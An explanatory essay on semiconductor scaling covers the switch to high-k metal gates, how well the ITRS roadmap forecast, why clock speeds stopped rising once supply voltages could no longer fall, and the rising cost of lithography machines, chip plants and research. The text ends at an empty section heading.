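MOS transistors, which Hoeneisen and Mead analysed, come in two types, NMOS and PMOS. In NMOS transistors, manufacturers add arsenic or phosphorus to the source and drain, at either end of the channel, which gives them free electrons. They add boron to the channel, which gives it holes, or missing electrons that behave like positive charges. A positive voltage on the gate pushes the holes away and attracts electrons to the channel's surface, where they form a conducting path from source to drain. PMOS transistors work the other way round. Most chips combine both types in an arrangement called CMOS, which ideally draws power only while the transistors are switching.

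The gate and the channel are the two plates of a capacitor, with the oxide as the insulator between them. In simplified form, the charge that a gate voltage V attracts to each unit of channel area is

Q = k × ε₀ × V / t

where t is the thickness of the insulator and ε₀ is a constant of nature. The dielectric constant k describes how strongly the charges inside the insulator respond to an electric field. It is about 3.9 for silicon dioxide, the insulator that chipmakers had used since the 1960s. As they shortened the channel and lowered the voltage, they had to make the oxide thinner so that the gate kept control. Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007), in *The High-k Solution*, an article by four Intel engineers, report that it shrank from about 100 nanometres to 1.2 in four decades. A layer 1.2 nanometres thick is about five atoms deep.

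Electrons can tunnel through a layer that thin. An electron behaves like a wave, which fades gradually inside an insulator. If some of the wave reaches the other side, the electron has a chance of appearing there. That chance falls roughly as exp(−2κt), where t is the layer's thickness and κ depends on the height of the insulator's energy barrier. In silicon dioxide, 2κ is about 11 per nanometre, so making the layer 0.2 nanometres thinner multiplies the leakage by about ten.

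Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) puts the leakage at close to 100 amperes per square centimetre for an oxide about 1 nanometre thick. How much leakage is acceptable depends on the product. In *Future roadblocks and solutions in silicon technology as outlined by the ITRS* (2003), Arden, an engineer at the German chipmaker Infineon, reproduces the roadmap's limits for different kinds of chip. The table below uses the thinnest oxide in each of the roadmap's ranges, with leakage estimated by applying the factor of ten to a starting value of 100 amperes per square centimetre at 1 nanometre.

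| | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips with low standby power** | | | | |
| Oxide thickness required (nm) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Leakage allowed (A/cm²) | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.0022 | 0.0031 |
| Estimated leakage (A/cm²) | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| **High-performance chips** | | | | |
| Oxide thickness required (nm) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Leakage allowed (A/cm²) | 15 | 156 | 938 | 4,000 |
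| Estimated leakage (A/cm²) | 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

By this estimate, silicon dioxide fails for both kinds of chip by 2005. High-performance chips exceed their leakage limit only slightly that year, while low-power chips leak about 45 times their limit. This fits the 2001 edition, whose contributors expected low-power chips to need a new insulator by around 2005 and to drive demand for it. Arden attributes the wall for high-performance chips mainly to reliability and the difficulty of controlling the oxide's thickness.

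### How a thicker layer can act like a thinner one

The charge in the channel depends on k/t, so a designer can make the insulator thicker without weakening the gate by choosing a material with a higher k. A layer of thickness t then acts like silicon dioxide of thickness

t_eq = t × 3.9 / k

For a layer 3 nanometres thick with a k of 20, t_eq is 0.585 nanometres. The gate controls the channel as if the oxide were about two atoms thick, but electrons have to tunnel through the full 3 nanometres.

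If the energy barrier were as high as in silicon dioxide, the extra 2.4 nanometres would reduce leakage by a factor of about a trillion. Real gains are much smaller, partly because high-k materials generally have lower barriers. Bohr and colleagues report that gate leakage in Intel's first high-k chips fell more than tenfold.

Tunnelling is a physical limit, but the minimum thickness behind the red cells also depended on the design assumption that the insulator would be silicon dioxide.

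### From the mid-1990s to a product

Intel and other large chipmakers began looking for a replacement insulator in the mid-1990s. Intel's engineers tried oxides of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum, among other materials. They built simple capacitors with them, charged and discharged these repeatedly, and checked whether they behaved the same way each time. For two years none did, because charge got stuck in the insulator.

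The problem came from how the engineers had made the layers. Their methods left surfaces that were very smooth by ordinary standards but still had tiny gaps where charge could collect. They switched to atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the surface until a single layer of atoms covers it and the gas has nothing left to react with. A second gas then adds the next layer. Hafnium and zirconium compounds deposited this way were much more stable.

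When the engineers built transistors with these compounds, the transistors needed too much voltage to turn on, and current moved through them slowly. Both problems came from combining the new insulator with a silicon gate. The charges that give a high-k material its strong response also vibrate, and the vibrations knock electrons in the channel off course. A metal gate contains hundreds of times more electrons than a silicon one and can screen out the vibrations. It also bonds better with the insulator, which solved the voltage problem. But NMOS and PMOS transistors need different metals, so the engineers had to find two.

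Intel had working transistors by mid-2003 and announced in November that it had identified suitable materials. The next difficulty was that some metals cannot withstand the heat used in manufacturing. Manufacturers normally build the gate first and then heat the wafer to repair damage from adding impurities to the source and drain. Intel decided to deposit the metal after the heating, although many of its competitors thought this too big a change. It committed to the new transistor in late 2004 and had a working memory chip with more than a billion transistors in January 2006.

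Other companies had still not settled on the materials by April 2007, when Semiconductor Digest's *Re-enabling Moore's Law with re-engineered gate stacks* (2007) reported agreement that the insulator would contain hafnium, but little agreement on which compound or which metals to use. Intel launched its first 16 processors with the new transistors that November, as it announced in *Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips Incorporate 45nm Hafnium-Based High-k Metal Gate* (2007).

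The 2001 edition identified the right problem and the right kind of solution, but predicted its arrival about two years too early. It was also wrong about which chips would use it first, at least at Intel, whose launch products were for servers and high-end PCs. Doering told Physics Today that high-k materials would not be ready for high-volume, low-power chips until the following generation.

The 2003 date for the wall was accurate in one respect. That year Intel put its 90-nanometre generation into production with an oxide 1.2 nanometres thick, and it could not thin the oxide further for the next generation. But it kept shrinking the rest of the transistor. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) projected that memory chips would reach a half-pitch of 90 nanometres in 2004, past the 100-nanometre wall. Chipmakers could miss one of the roadmap's requirements for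 several years and still make denser chips, though they got less benefit from each new generation.

### Did coordination remove the walls?

Paolo Gargini, who led the international roadmap for many years, credits it with removing several red brick walls. He argues that its contributors saw in the 1990s that the silicon-gate transistor was nearing its limits, and gave researchers enough time to redesign it. By 2011 manufacturers had introduced high-k insulators with metal gates, silicon stretched so that electrons move through it faster, and transistors whose gate wraps around an upright fin. Kyu, drawing partly on examples Gargini collected, estimates that it typically takes 12 to 15 years to get from the search for a breakthrough to mass production. If that is right, a company needs to start the search more than a decade before the problem would appear in its products.

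Spencer and Seidel wrote that the roadmap had a profound effect on American chip research. George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the National Academies that collaboration between competitors had helped shape the industry.

The search for a high-k insulator provides some support. After the 1997 edition drew attention to the problem, SEMATECH and the SRC jointly funded a research centre at North Carolina State University, where researchers from 14 universities evaluated hundreds of combinations of insulators and gate materials. Carlton Osburn, who directed the centre, told Physics Today that it played a pivotal role in identifying hafnium oxides as the best candidates.

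But Intel had started its own research around 1996, before the centre existed, and Bell Labs and IBM were also working on the problem in secret. These companies could tell without a roadmap that thinner oxides leaked, although the 1994 edition had already listed thinner insulators as a challenge and may have had some influence even on the early work. Steven Hillenius of the SRC acknowledged the secret research but said that no single company "had it all". Osburn and Hillenius had an interest in crediting shared research, as Intel's engineers did in crediting mainly Intel.

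Shared research probably helped to narrow the list of materials, and companies probably did most of the remaining work separately. Intel kept the composition of its metals secret. IBM built the gate before heating the wafer and used a single gate metal, while Intel built it afterwards and used two.

The roadmap's numbers were targets as well as forecasts, which also makes it hard to judge the roadmap by how often the industry met them. In 1994 the coordinators assumed that Moore's law would continue for another 15 years. Many experts objected, but nobody could agree on how to model a slowdown. The 2001 edition described its headline numbers as a business incentive to offset the working groups' caution, and warned readers not to assume that a number would be achieved just because it was in a table. When chipmakers hit a target on time, the contributors may have predicted it well, or the companies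 may have aimed for it. Publishing a date may even have encouraged companies to beat it, which would help explain why the 100-nanometre wall kept moving closer.

Kyu tested the tables by following one row, the area of a memory cell, through successive editions. In the 2001 edition, the first red entry was 0.0041 square micrometres, for 2013. The contributors relaxed their targets in 2003 and 2005. By 2007 researchers had a solution, which required a radical change in the transistor's structure. The 2013 edition gives 0.0047 square micrometres for that year and 0.0041 for 2014, so the industry was about a year behind a target that nobody knew how to reach in 2001. The result is impressive, but it covers only one row and does not show what would have happened without the roadmap.

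Two comparisons suggest that a shared timetable was neither necessary nor sufficient to keep progress on schedule. Moore's law had held for more than 25 years before the first roadmap, though the problems were easier then. The disk industry had its own roadmap in the 2010s, but heat-assisted recording still arrived about seven years late.

Kyu concludes that cause and effect are difficult to demonstrate. The roadmap had no plan for carrying out the research, and no person or organisation was responsible for reaching its milestones. Companies had to fund the research themselves, as Intel, AMD and Motorola did when they formed the EUV LLC.

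Coordination probably mattered most for suppliers. A large chipmaker can develop its own transistor, but it depends on other companies for exposure machines, masks and resists, which all have to be ready at about the same time. Coordination can also lead a whole industry to prepare for the wrong thing, as it did with 157-nanometre lithography.

### Why the roadmap ended

The last edition of the ITRS came out in 2016. By then only a few companies were still developing the most advanced processes, and each had its own secret roadmap and little reason to compare plans with rivals, according to Semiconductor Digest. The industry had also split into companies that design chips and companies that manufacture them for others. Makers of phones and other devices increasingly decided what chips should do, whereas the early roadmaps had started from what chip manufacturers could build.

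The final forecast concerned cost. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported that, by the roadmap's analysis, shrinking transistors would no longer make economic sense by 2021, and manufacturers would then have to increase density by stacking transistors in layers. HPCwire called this an "economic wall" but noted that the contributors still insisted Moore's law would continue for some time. The forecast was at least partly too pessimistic, because ten years later chipmakers were still buying machines that print finer lines.

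The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which the engineering society IEEE sponsors, replaced the ITRS and published its first report in 2017. The report's first red entry for memory cell area was four years ahead, at about 0.0012 square micrometres in 2021, compared with 12 years in the 2001 ITRS. Gargini, who later led the IRDS, expected flat chip layouts to reach fundamental limits by about 2025 and three-dimensional ones to allow at least another 15 years of growth.

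## Why processor clock speeds stopped rising

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors forecast a clock speed of 28.8 gigahertz (billion steps per second) for 2016, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at 4 to 5 gigahertz. Chipmakers had kept shrinking their transistors, but they could no longer lower the voltage in proportion, so a faster clock would have made the chips too hot.

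### How shrinking kept chips cool

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a MOS transistor so that it still behaves like the original (*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, 1974). Engineers divide the voltages and all the dimensions, including the thickness of the gate oxide, by some factor κ, and multiply the doping by κ.

Lowering the voltage and increasing the doping as the channel shrinks prevents the punch-through that Hoeneisen and Mead had worried about. Their formula for the thickness w of the layers around the source and drain is w² = 2εV/(Ne), where V is the voltage and N is the doping. If the channel shrinks by a factor of κ, dividing V by κ and multiplying N by κ divides w by κ too, so the layers shrink along with the channel.

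The same rules, now called Dennard scaling, keep the heat under control. Each time a transistor charges the circuit it drives, it draws an energy of CV² from the supply, where C is the circuit's capacitance. At f charges per second, the power is

P = C × V² × f

The table shows what happens when engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, which fits twice as many transistors into the same area.

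| | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance C | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage V | ÷ 1.4 | unchanged |
| Clock speed f | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | unchanged |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area | unchanged | × 2 |

As transistors shrink, chips get faster and denser without getting hotter if the voltage falls too. If the voltage stays fixed, power per unit area doubles with each generation of smaller transistors and is 32 times as high after five.

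Dennard and colleagues tested their rules on transistors with gate oxides 100 and 20 nanometres thick. As predicted, the smaller ones switched on at a fifth of the voltage and carried about a fifth of the current. The team concluded that the cooling problem would stay essentially the same even with many more circuits on a chip.

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues write in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that chipmakers never followed the scaling rules completely, but that for thirty years designers could count on the next generation of technology to rescue a struggling project. Designers also raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved, by doing less work in each clock cycle. In *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013), Kahng, a co-chair of the roadmap's design group, explains that this method was nearing its limit by 2001. A cycle had become almost as short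 as 12 delays of a basic logic circuit, which the group considered the minimum for useful work. From then on, clock speeds could rise only as fast as transistor speeds, which the roadmap expected to increase by 17 percent a year.

### Why the voltage could not keep falling

A transistor's current grows roughly with the square of the amount by which the gate voltage exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, lowering the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 cuts the current to a third and more than doubles the time each switching operation takes. The slowdown is smaller in very short transistors. To keep the speed, designers have to lower the threshold as well.

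But a transistor below its threshold isn't completely off. An energy barrier separates the source from the channel, and the gate works by raising or lowering it. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross anyway. Their share falls exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by kT, the same kind of formula that gives the chance of heat reversing a magnetic grain. The change in gate voltage needed to change this leakage tenfold is

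S = (kT/e) × ln 10 × (1 + Cd/Cox)

where e is the charge of the electron, Cox the capacitance of the gate insulator and Cd that of the silicon just below it. The gate voltage is divided between the insulator and the silicon, and only the part across the silicon moves the barrier. The last factor accounts for this loss and cannot be less than 1 in an ordinary transistor. At room temperature, the rest of the formula comes to 60 millivolts.

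When S is 60 millivolts, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts increases leakage by a factor of 10^(100/60), or about 46. The next table applies this to a chip with a billion transistors, each of which carries 100 billionths of an ampere at its threshold. At 100 °C, a realistic temperature for a busy chip, S is at least 74 millivolts.

| Threshold | Leakage of the chip at 27 °C | Leakage at 100 °C |
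|---|---|---|
| 0.4 V | 0.00002 A | 0.0004 A |
| 0.3 V | 0.001 A | 0.009 A |
| 0.2 V | 0.05 A | 0.2 A |
| 0.1 V | 2 A | 4 A |
| 0 V | 100 A | 100 A |

These are best cases, because real transistors have a larger S and their thresholds vary. Naffziger (2006) showed that leakage differed by a factor of more than three among chips whose top speeds differed by a factor of 1.25. The smallest gates on a chip determine how much it leaks and the slowest determine how fast it can run, so designers who lower the threshold to speed up the slow transistors also increase leakage from the ones that already leak the most.

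Dennard and colleagues had identified this problem in 1974. They calculated that S would be the same in the shrunken transistor as in the original, and wrote that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". This caused little trouble at first because commercial transistors then had thresholds of about 2 volts. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors addressed the problem again in guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004, and expected it to remain manageable until then.

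The new gate insulators of 2007 didn't solve this problem either, because they stopped electrons from tunnelling through the gate, and this leakage flows from source to drain. A stronger gate, or one that wraps around the channel, brings the last factor in the formula closer to 1 but doesn't lower the 60-millivolt minimum.

The spread of electron energies at a given temperature is a limit of nature. The 60-millivolt bound is a limit of design, because it applies only to transistors that control current by raising and lowering a barrier. The limit on a chip's heat is mostly one of cost, since it depends on what customers will pay for cooling and electricity. Clock speeds stopped rising because chipmakers ran into all three limits together.

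### How the forecasters did

The table gives the clock speeds, in gigahertz, that three editions of the roadmap projected.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.1 | 3.0 | |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| 2018 | | 53.2 | 10.7 |
| 2022 | | | 14.3 |

Between the 2001 and 2003 editions, the roadmap's contributors raised their forecast of clock speed in 2007 by more than a third. Both editions projected growth of about 17 percent a year after 2007, and the 2005 edition kept that rate. In July 2005 Robert Doering, the American industry's representative on the roadmap committee, still called the new proposal "significantly more aggressive" on several key scaling parameters, though he also planned to stress the growing difficulties (*Chip Industry Entering New Era*, 2005).

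The 2007 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors cut its projected growth rate for clock speeds to about 8 percent a year. It cited the recent slowdown in clock speeds and a limit of 200 watts per chip, which it described as the most power users could afford to manage. Kahng gives the limit as 130 watts and attributes it to the market.

Even the lower forecast was much too high. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2022 peaked at 5.8 gigahertz, well under half the 14.3 gigahertz in the table. Kahng writes that by 2011 specialists had found that leakage ruled out even a slower improvement in transistor speed of 13 percent a year. He thought clock speeds would probably rise 4 percent a year from 2013.

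The earlier editions went wrong in their voltage forecasts. The 2001 edition predicted that high-performance chips would go from 1.1 volts to 0.7 by 2007 and 0.4 by 2016. The 2007 edition's forecast still started at 1.1 volts and fell only to 0.8 by 2016. Because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, a chip at 0.8 volts uses four times as much energy per operation as one at 0.4.

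A rough calculation suggests that this voltage error explains most of the shortfall in clock speeds. The 2001 edition forecast that a high-performance chip in 2016 would run at 28.8 gigahertz on 0.4 volts and use up to 288 watts. At 0.8 volts, the same chip would use about 1,150 watts at that speed. To stay within the 198 watts that the 2007 edition allowed, it would have to slow to 4.9 gigahertz. That is close to what manufacturers achieved, but the match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out leakage and assumes that everything else in the 2001 forecast was right.

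### Forecasts or targets?

The roadmap's numbers were targets as well as forecasts, so its early clock-speed figures may not show what the contributors expected. In slides about the roadmap, Kahng (2002) listed the difference between a requirement and a prediction as one of its internal tensions.

Kahng's later account gives the best evidence that the contributors kept the numbers high on purpose. When they revised the clock forecast in 2007, they could already see that clock speeds in real products were levelling off. They considered forecasting no growth, but decided that this would stall work on transistors and circuits that other kinds of chip needed, so they chose 8 percent. To keep the hypothetical processor's power flat, they also had to assume that the share of its circuits switching at any moment would fall by 5 percent a year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic".

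People with no obvious reason to set targets also expected similar increases in clock speed. The book chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 gigahertz, predicted 10 gigahertz within five years. The prediction started from the past trend of clock speed doubling every three years.

Somebody later asked Dennard whether the roadmap's targets reflected a failure to foresee the slowdown or were simply ambitions, kept until they had to be abandoned. He replied by email that he could not comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts, and added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." Chipmakers had indeed seen one predicted limit of optical lithography after another prove wrong, so one more warning may not have seemed a good reason to lower the targets.

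Many contributors probably believed before about 2004 that clock speeds would keep rising, and the 2007 figures were probably closer to targets than forecasts. Either way, the published tables were a poor guide to future computer speeds for anyone outside the industry. A software company that planned for 15 gigahertz in 2010 would have been wrong by a factor of three or more.

### Attempts to switch with less voltage

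Cooling is the most direct way to lower S, because S is proportional to absolute temperature. Dennard and colleagues considered dividing the temperature by κ too. They set the idea aside because electrons move more easily in cold silicon, so their rule for the current would no longer hold, and because they wanted transistors that worked at room temperature and above. Their fivefold shrink would have required running the chip at about 60 kelvin, or −213 °C. Taur (2002) argued that low-temperature operation gave designers more freedom and could let transistors keep shrinking to near 10 nanometres.

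In liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, the minimum S is 15 millivolts instead of 60. Designers could in principle cut every voltage to a quarter without increasing the ratio of leakage to useful current, and each switching operation would take a sixteenth of the energy. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature. An ideal one needs 2.9 joules of work for every joule it removes, so the total energy, including refrigeration, would be about a quarter of the original. If a real one needs 10 joules, the total is 69 percent of the original, a modest saving given that the computer has to be kept in a cryostat.

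Cold transistors also need more uniform threshold voltages. Thresholds vary partly because of the random scatter of doping atoms that Wallmark and Marcus described, and cooling doesn't reduce that scatter. A threshold 30 millivolts too low roughly triples a transistor's leakage at room temperature, but multiplies it by a hundred at 77 kelvin.

Tunnel transistors avoid this limit by changing how electrons enter the channel. In an ordinary transistor, leakage comes from the few electrons with enough energy to climb over the barrier. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through a thin barrier, from a filled band of energies in the source to an empty band in the channel. The gate shifts the two bands relative to each other. When they no longer overlap, electrons in the source have no states at the same energy to tunnel into, and the high-energy electrons that cause leakage in an ordinary transistor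 are mostly absent. A change of less than 60 millivolts in gate voltage can therefore cut the current tenfold.

The difficulty is getting enough current when the transistor is on. Few electrons tunnel in silicon, so the current is weak and the transistor takes longer to charge the next circuit. Other semiconductors allow more tunnelling but are harder to build into a silicon chip. Defects also give electrons intermediate states to hop through, which restores some of the leakage. Laboratory devices have often achieved a steep slope only at currents too small for a fast processor, so they would save power but not provide the higher speeds chipmakers wanted.

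A negative-capacitance transistor keeps the ordinary barrier and is designed to reduce the last factor in the formula for S below 1. In 2008, Sayeef Salahuddin and Supriyo Datta proposed making one by adding a ferroelectric layer to the gate. The charges inside this layer can shift so strongly that the voltage across it falls as its charge rises. The layer then acts as if its capacitance were negative, and the voltage at the silicon changes by more than the voltage on the gate. If the factor were 0.75, S would be 45 millivolts.

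A ferroelectric layer on its own tends to flip abruptly from one state to the other and to flip back at a different voltage. A transistor that behaves this way is useful as a memory but unreliable as a switch, so engineers have to match the layer to the rest of the transistor over the whole range of voltages. Researchers also disagree about whether the steep slopes they have measured come from a stable negative capacitance or from a brief effect that occurs while the material is flipping and might not work billions of times a second.

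Neither device has replaced the standard transistor. A replacement would have to combine a low S with a high current, thresholds that match across billions of copies, and a manufacturing process that existing factories can adopt. The 60-millivolt bound has held in commercial processors since engineers first described it, although it is not absolute.

### More processors instead of faster ones

Chipmakers used their extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. If running a core 20 percent slower allows a 20 percent lower voltage, its power use falls to about half (0.8³), so two such cores use roughly as much power as the original one. Together they do 1.6 times as much work if programmers can divide the task evenly between them. If only half of the task can be divided, the gain is about 7 percent, and if none of it can, the program runs more slowly than before.

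The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributed the move to parallel processors to limits on power consumption, and said the dramatic exponential growth in single-processor performance had ended. Total output per chip kept rising, but the transistors in each core still need a threshold voltage high enough to limit leakage current.

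## What each successive way around a limit cost

Getting past a predicted limit usually meant buying more expensive machines. Moore recalled that an exposure machine cost about $12,000 when Intel set up its first factory in 1968. By 1994, a production machine sold for $2 million to $3 million, according to Henderson. DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML steps up R&D expenditure* (2017) gives the price of an EUV machine as €100 million, and Cutress puts a High-NA machine in 2026 at close to $380 million.

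Prices therefore rose about 23 percent a year from 1968 to 1994 and about 17 percent a year from 1994 to 2026. Both rates include inflation, which accounts for only two or three points of the second. They also depend on the starting point. In 1995 Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years, and later growth from that figure is only about 13 percent a year.

### What the money bought

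The table compares a mid-1990s machine with a High-NA machine. The throughput figure for the older machine is the midpoint of the 30 to 50 wafers an hour that optical machines processed in 1991.

| | Mid-1990s | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $2.5 million | $380 million | × 150 |
| Wafers per hour | 40, each 200 mm wide | 135, each 300 mm wide | × 7.6 in area |
| Finest feature | 350 nm | 8 nm | × 1,900 in features per area |

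The machine price per unit of area exposed each hour rose about twentyfold. But a given area now holds about 1,900 times as many of the finest features, so the machine cost per feature fell by a factor of almost 100.

The real gain is smaller because chips now need more exposures. Henderson counted up to 20 rounds of patterning per chip, while Patel and Koch (2025), in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, put a current process at around 100 layers. If every exposure ran on the most expensive machine, this fivefold increase would cut the gain to about 20. Most layers run on cheaper machines, so the real gain is probably between 20 and the unadjusted figure.

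### When High-NA pays for itself

At a conference in early 2025, IBM presented data showing that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as one ordinary EUV exposure. Patel and Koch conclude that High-NA saves money only where it replaces at least three ordinary exposures. IBM estimates that a sequence with four masks costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as a single High-NA exposure. The four ordinary exposures alone would cost 1.6 times as much, and the extra etching and deposition probably explain the rest.

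The purchase price accounts for only part of the factor of 2.5. A post on SemiWiki gives the price of a current ordinary EUV machine as about $235 million, which makes High-NA 1.6 times as expensive. High-NA machines are also slower. They processed 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, while the technology blog Live in the Future gives about 200 for ordinary EUV. Together, these figures make a High-NA exposure 2.4 times as expensive, close to IBM's ratio. However, the blog gives 175 wafers an hour for High-NA. At that rate the ratio would be 1.85, and one High-NA exposure would already be cheaper than two ordinary ones.

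Throughput depends on how much light each layer needs. In 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that the most complex layers need so much that High-NA would not be cost-effective until at least 2030 (recounted in van Gerven, 2025, *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis*). *High NA EUV lithography*, from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes for these machines, makes the opposite case. It reports an improvement of about 60 percent in the dose needed for some dense holes and pillars, and says that multiple patterning takes longer and lowers the share of working chips.

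TSMC's plan to start using High-NA in volume production in 2030 is consistent with the SemiAnalysis estimate. Intel moved earlier, and the change should save it money on at least one layer. In its tests, a single High-NA exposure replaced three ordinary ones and more than 40 process steps. But Patel and Koch found a cost advantage in only about three layers of Intel's next process, so the saving on a whole chip is small.

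Larger masks would help more. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that they could raise output by 40 percent. If the machines cost the same to buy and run, this would cut the ratio from 2.5 to 1.8. But factories would have to wait until about 2033 for them, and suppliers would have to rebuild the equipment that makes, cleans and handles masks.

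### The bill for developing EUV

ASML's *EUV lithography systems* states that the company invested more than €6 billion in EUV research and development over 17 years, the price of 60 machines in 2017. By October 2017, ASML had delivered six machines that year and had orders for 23 more. Those 29 machines would bring in less than half of what it had spent on research and development, before subtracting the cost of building them.

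ASML's customers also contributed. Besides the EUV LLC's $250 million, Intel, Samsung and TSMC pledged €1.38 billion in 2012 for future machines, including ones for larger wafers. Adding these sums to ASML's figure would not give a reliable total, because that figure may already include some of the customers' money. The total would also leave out what Zeiss and the makers of masks and resists spent themselves.

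The cost of getting past the limits of optical lithography also includes failed attempts, such as X-ray lithography, on which IBM spent a billion dollars. Nobody knew in advance which successor would work, so the industry paid for several.

Once EUV worked, it could lower the cost of a layer despite the price of the machine. According to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*, one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of older patterning at the 7-nanometre generation. ASML also raised the machines' throughput from 125 to 170 wafers an hour with a model it introduced in 2019, which cuts the machine cost per wafer by about a quarter if the price stays the same.

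### Factories, and the companies that can afford them

Moore wrote in 1995 that chip plants under construction would cost more than $2 billion each, and that work on the first $3 billion plant would start by 1998. He was worried because capital costs were rising far faster than revenue.

Rock's law, also called Moore's second law, holds that the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. Kyu calls it roughly true and gives a cost of $14 billion for 2015. But doubling every four years from Moore's $2 billion would have brought the cost to $64 billion by then. Moore's and Kyu's figures imply that it doubled about every seven years, or grew 10 percent a year. *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, from Tom's Hardware, puts more recent leading-edge plants at $20 billion to $30 billion, which suggests growth has not sped up since.

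Even at the slower rate, few companies can keep up. George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the National Academies that chipmakers traditionally had to invest about 23 percent of their revenue in manufacturing and facilities. At that share, a company that builds a $2 billion plant every four years needs annual revenue of about $2.2 billion. If the plant costs $25 billion, the company needs about $27 billion.

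The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts a dozen chip manufacturers at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. Many of the companies that dropped out now use contract manufacturers. One plant can serve many designers, so the industry needs fewer plants. Scalise was suspicious of this arrangement in 2001 because contract manufacturers were investing about as much as their entire revenue, far more than he thought a reasonable business could tolerate. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, is now one of the three companies left at the leading edge.

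ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines and has few buyers, so the machines' prices may reflect bargaining power as well as the difficulty of the technology.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* how much research it takes to keep Moore's law going. They treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Chip density had kept doubling about every two years, so any rise in the number of researchers meant a proportional fall in their productivity.

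"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 percent a year over four decades.

The estimate is sensitive to the method. One draft, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, gave a factor of 25, and an abstract from early 2017, reproduced on the blog Wit and Wisdom of an Engineer (2017), gave 75. The figures probably differ because they depend on whose research is counted as work on Moore's law. A large chipmaker also pays for research on software and circuit design, and much of the research on density is done at suppliers such as ASML. All three versions show change in the same direction, but 18 is not a precise measurement.

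As the OECD points out, the number of "researchers" is also not a headcount, because it is based on research budgets, which pay for equipment and materials too. If the price of experimental machines rises faster than wages, the number goes up even when no one has been hired. This makes it a weaker measure of how hard ideas are to find, but that matters less here because a chipmaker has to pay for the machines either way.

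Equitable Growth raises a more basic objection, questioning whether exponential growth should be the default just because such models are easy to write down. By Kyu's figures, Intel's 386 processor of 1985 had 275,000 transistors and a processor of 2004 had 140 million. Doubling the 2004 count adds about 500 times as many transistors as doubling the 1985 count. Measured by transistors added, researchers became much more productive. However, Moore's law is a claim about doubling, so percentage growth is the right measure for what it costs to stay on that trend.

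*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that companies are producing more patents, on average, per unit of research input. After controlling for growth in patents, though, it found that companies' growth has declined. These results are compatible with an 18-fold increase in the effort behind Moore's law, because a patent can cover a small improvement. Engineers may have as many ideas as ever while each one adds less to transistor density.

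The chip industry could afford the extra effort because its sales also grew. If skilled wages rose by 4 or 5 percent a year, research effort that grew by 7 percent a year cost about 12 percent more each year. Sales grew by roughly 15 percent a year over the long term, according to Doering, so companies did not have to spend a rising share of their revenue on research.

### Cheaper disks at higher prices

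Disk makers had no such growth to draw on. They took more than 25 years to develop heat-assisted recording, and only three of them are left. Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, gives Seagate's revenue as $14.9 billion in 2012 and $12.2 billion in the financial year that ended in mid-2026. The company had to develop a new way of writing data while its market stagnated, which may be one reason the technology took so long.

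Heat-assisted recording now appears to be lowering the cost of storage, but buyers aren't benefiting. In the last quarter of that year, Seagate took in $3.6 billion, up 47 percent from a year earlier, and shipped 218 million terabytes, up 34 percent. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, also rose sharply.

| Seagate, final quarter of the financial year | 2025 | 2026 |
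|---|---|---|
| Revenue per terabyte | $15.00 | $16.50 |
| Gross margin | 37.4% | 52.3% |
| Production cost per terabyte | $9.40 | $7.90 |

By this calculation, the cost of making a terabyte fell about 16 percent in a year while the price rose 10 percent. The figures cover all of Seagate's products, so denser disks may not explain the whole fall in cost. Seagate attributes its results to strong demand from cloud companies. With only three makers, competition may also be too weak to bring prices down.

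### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

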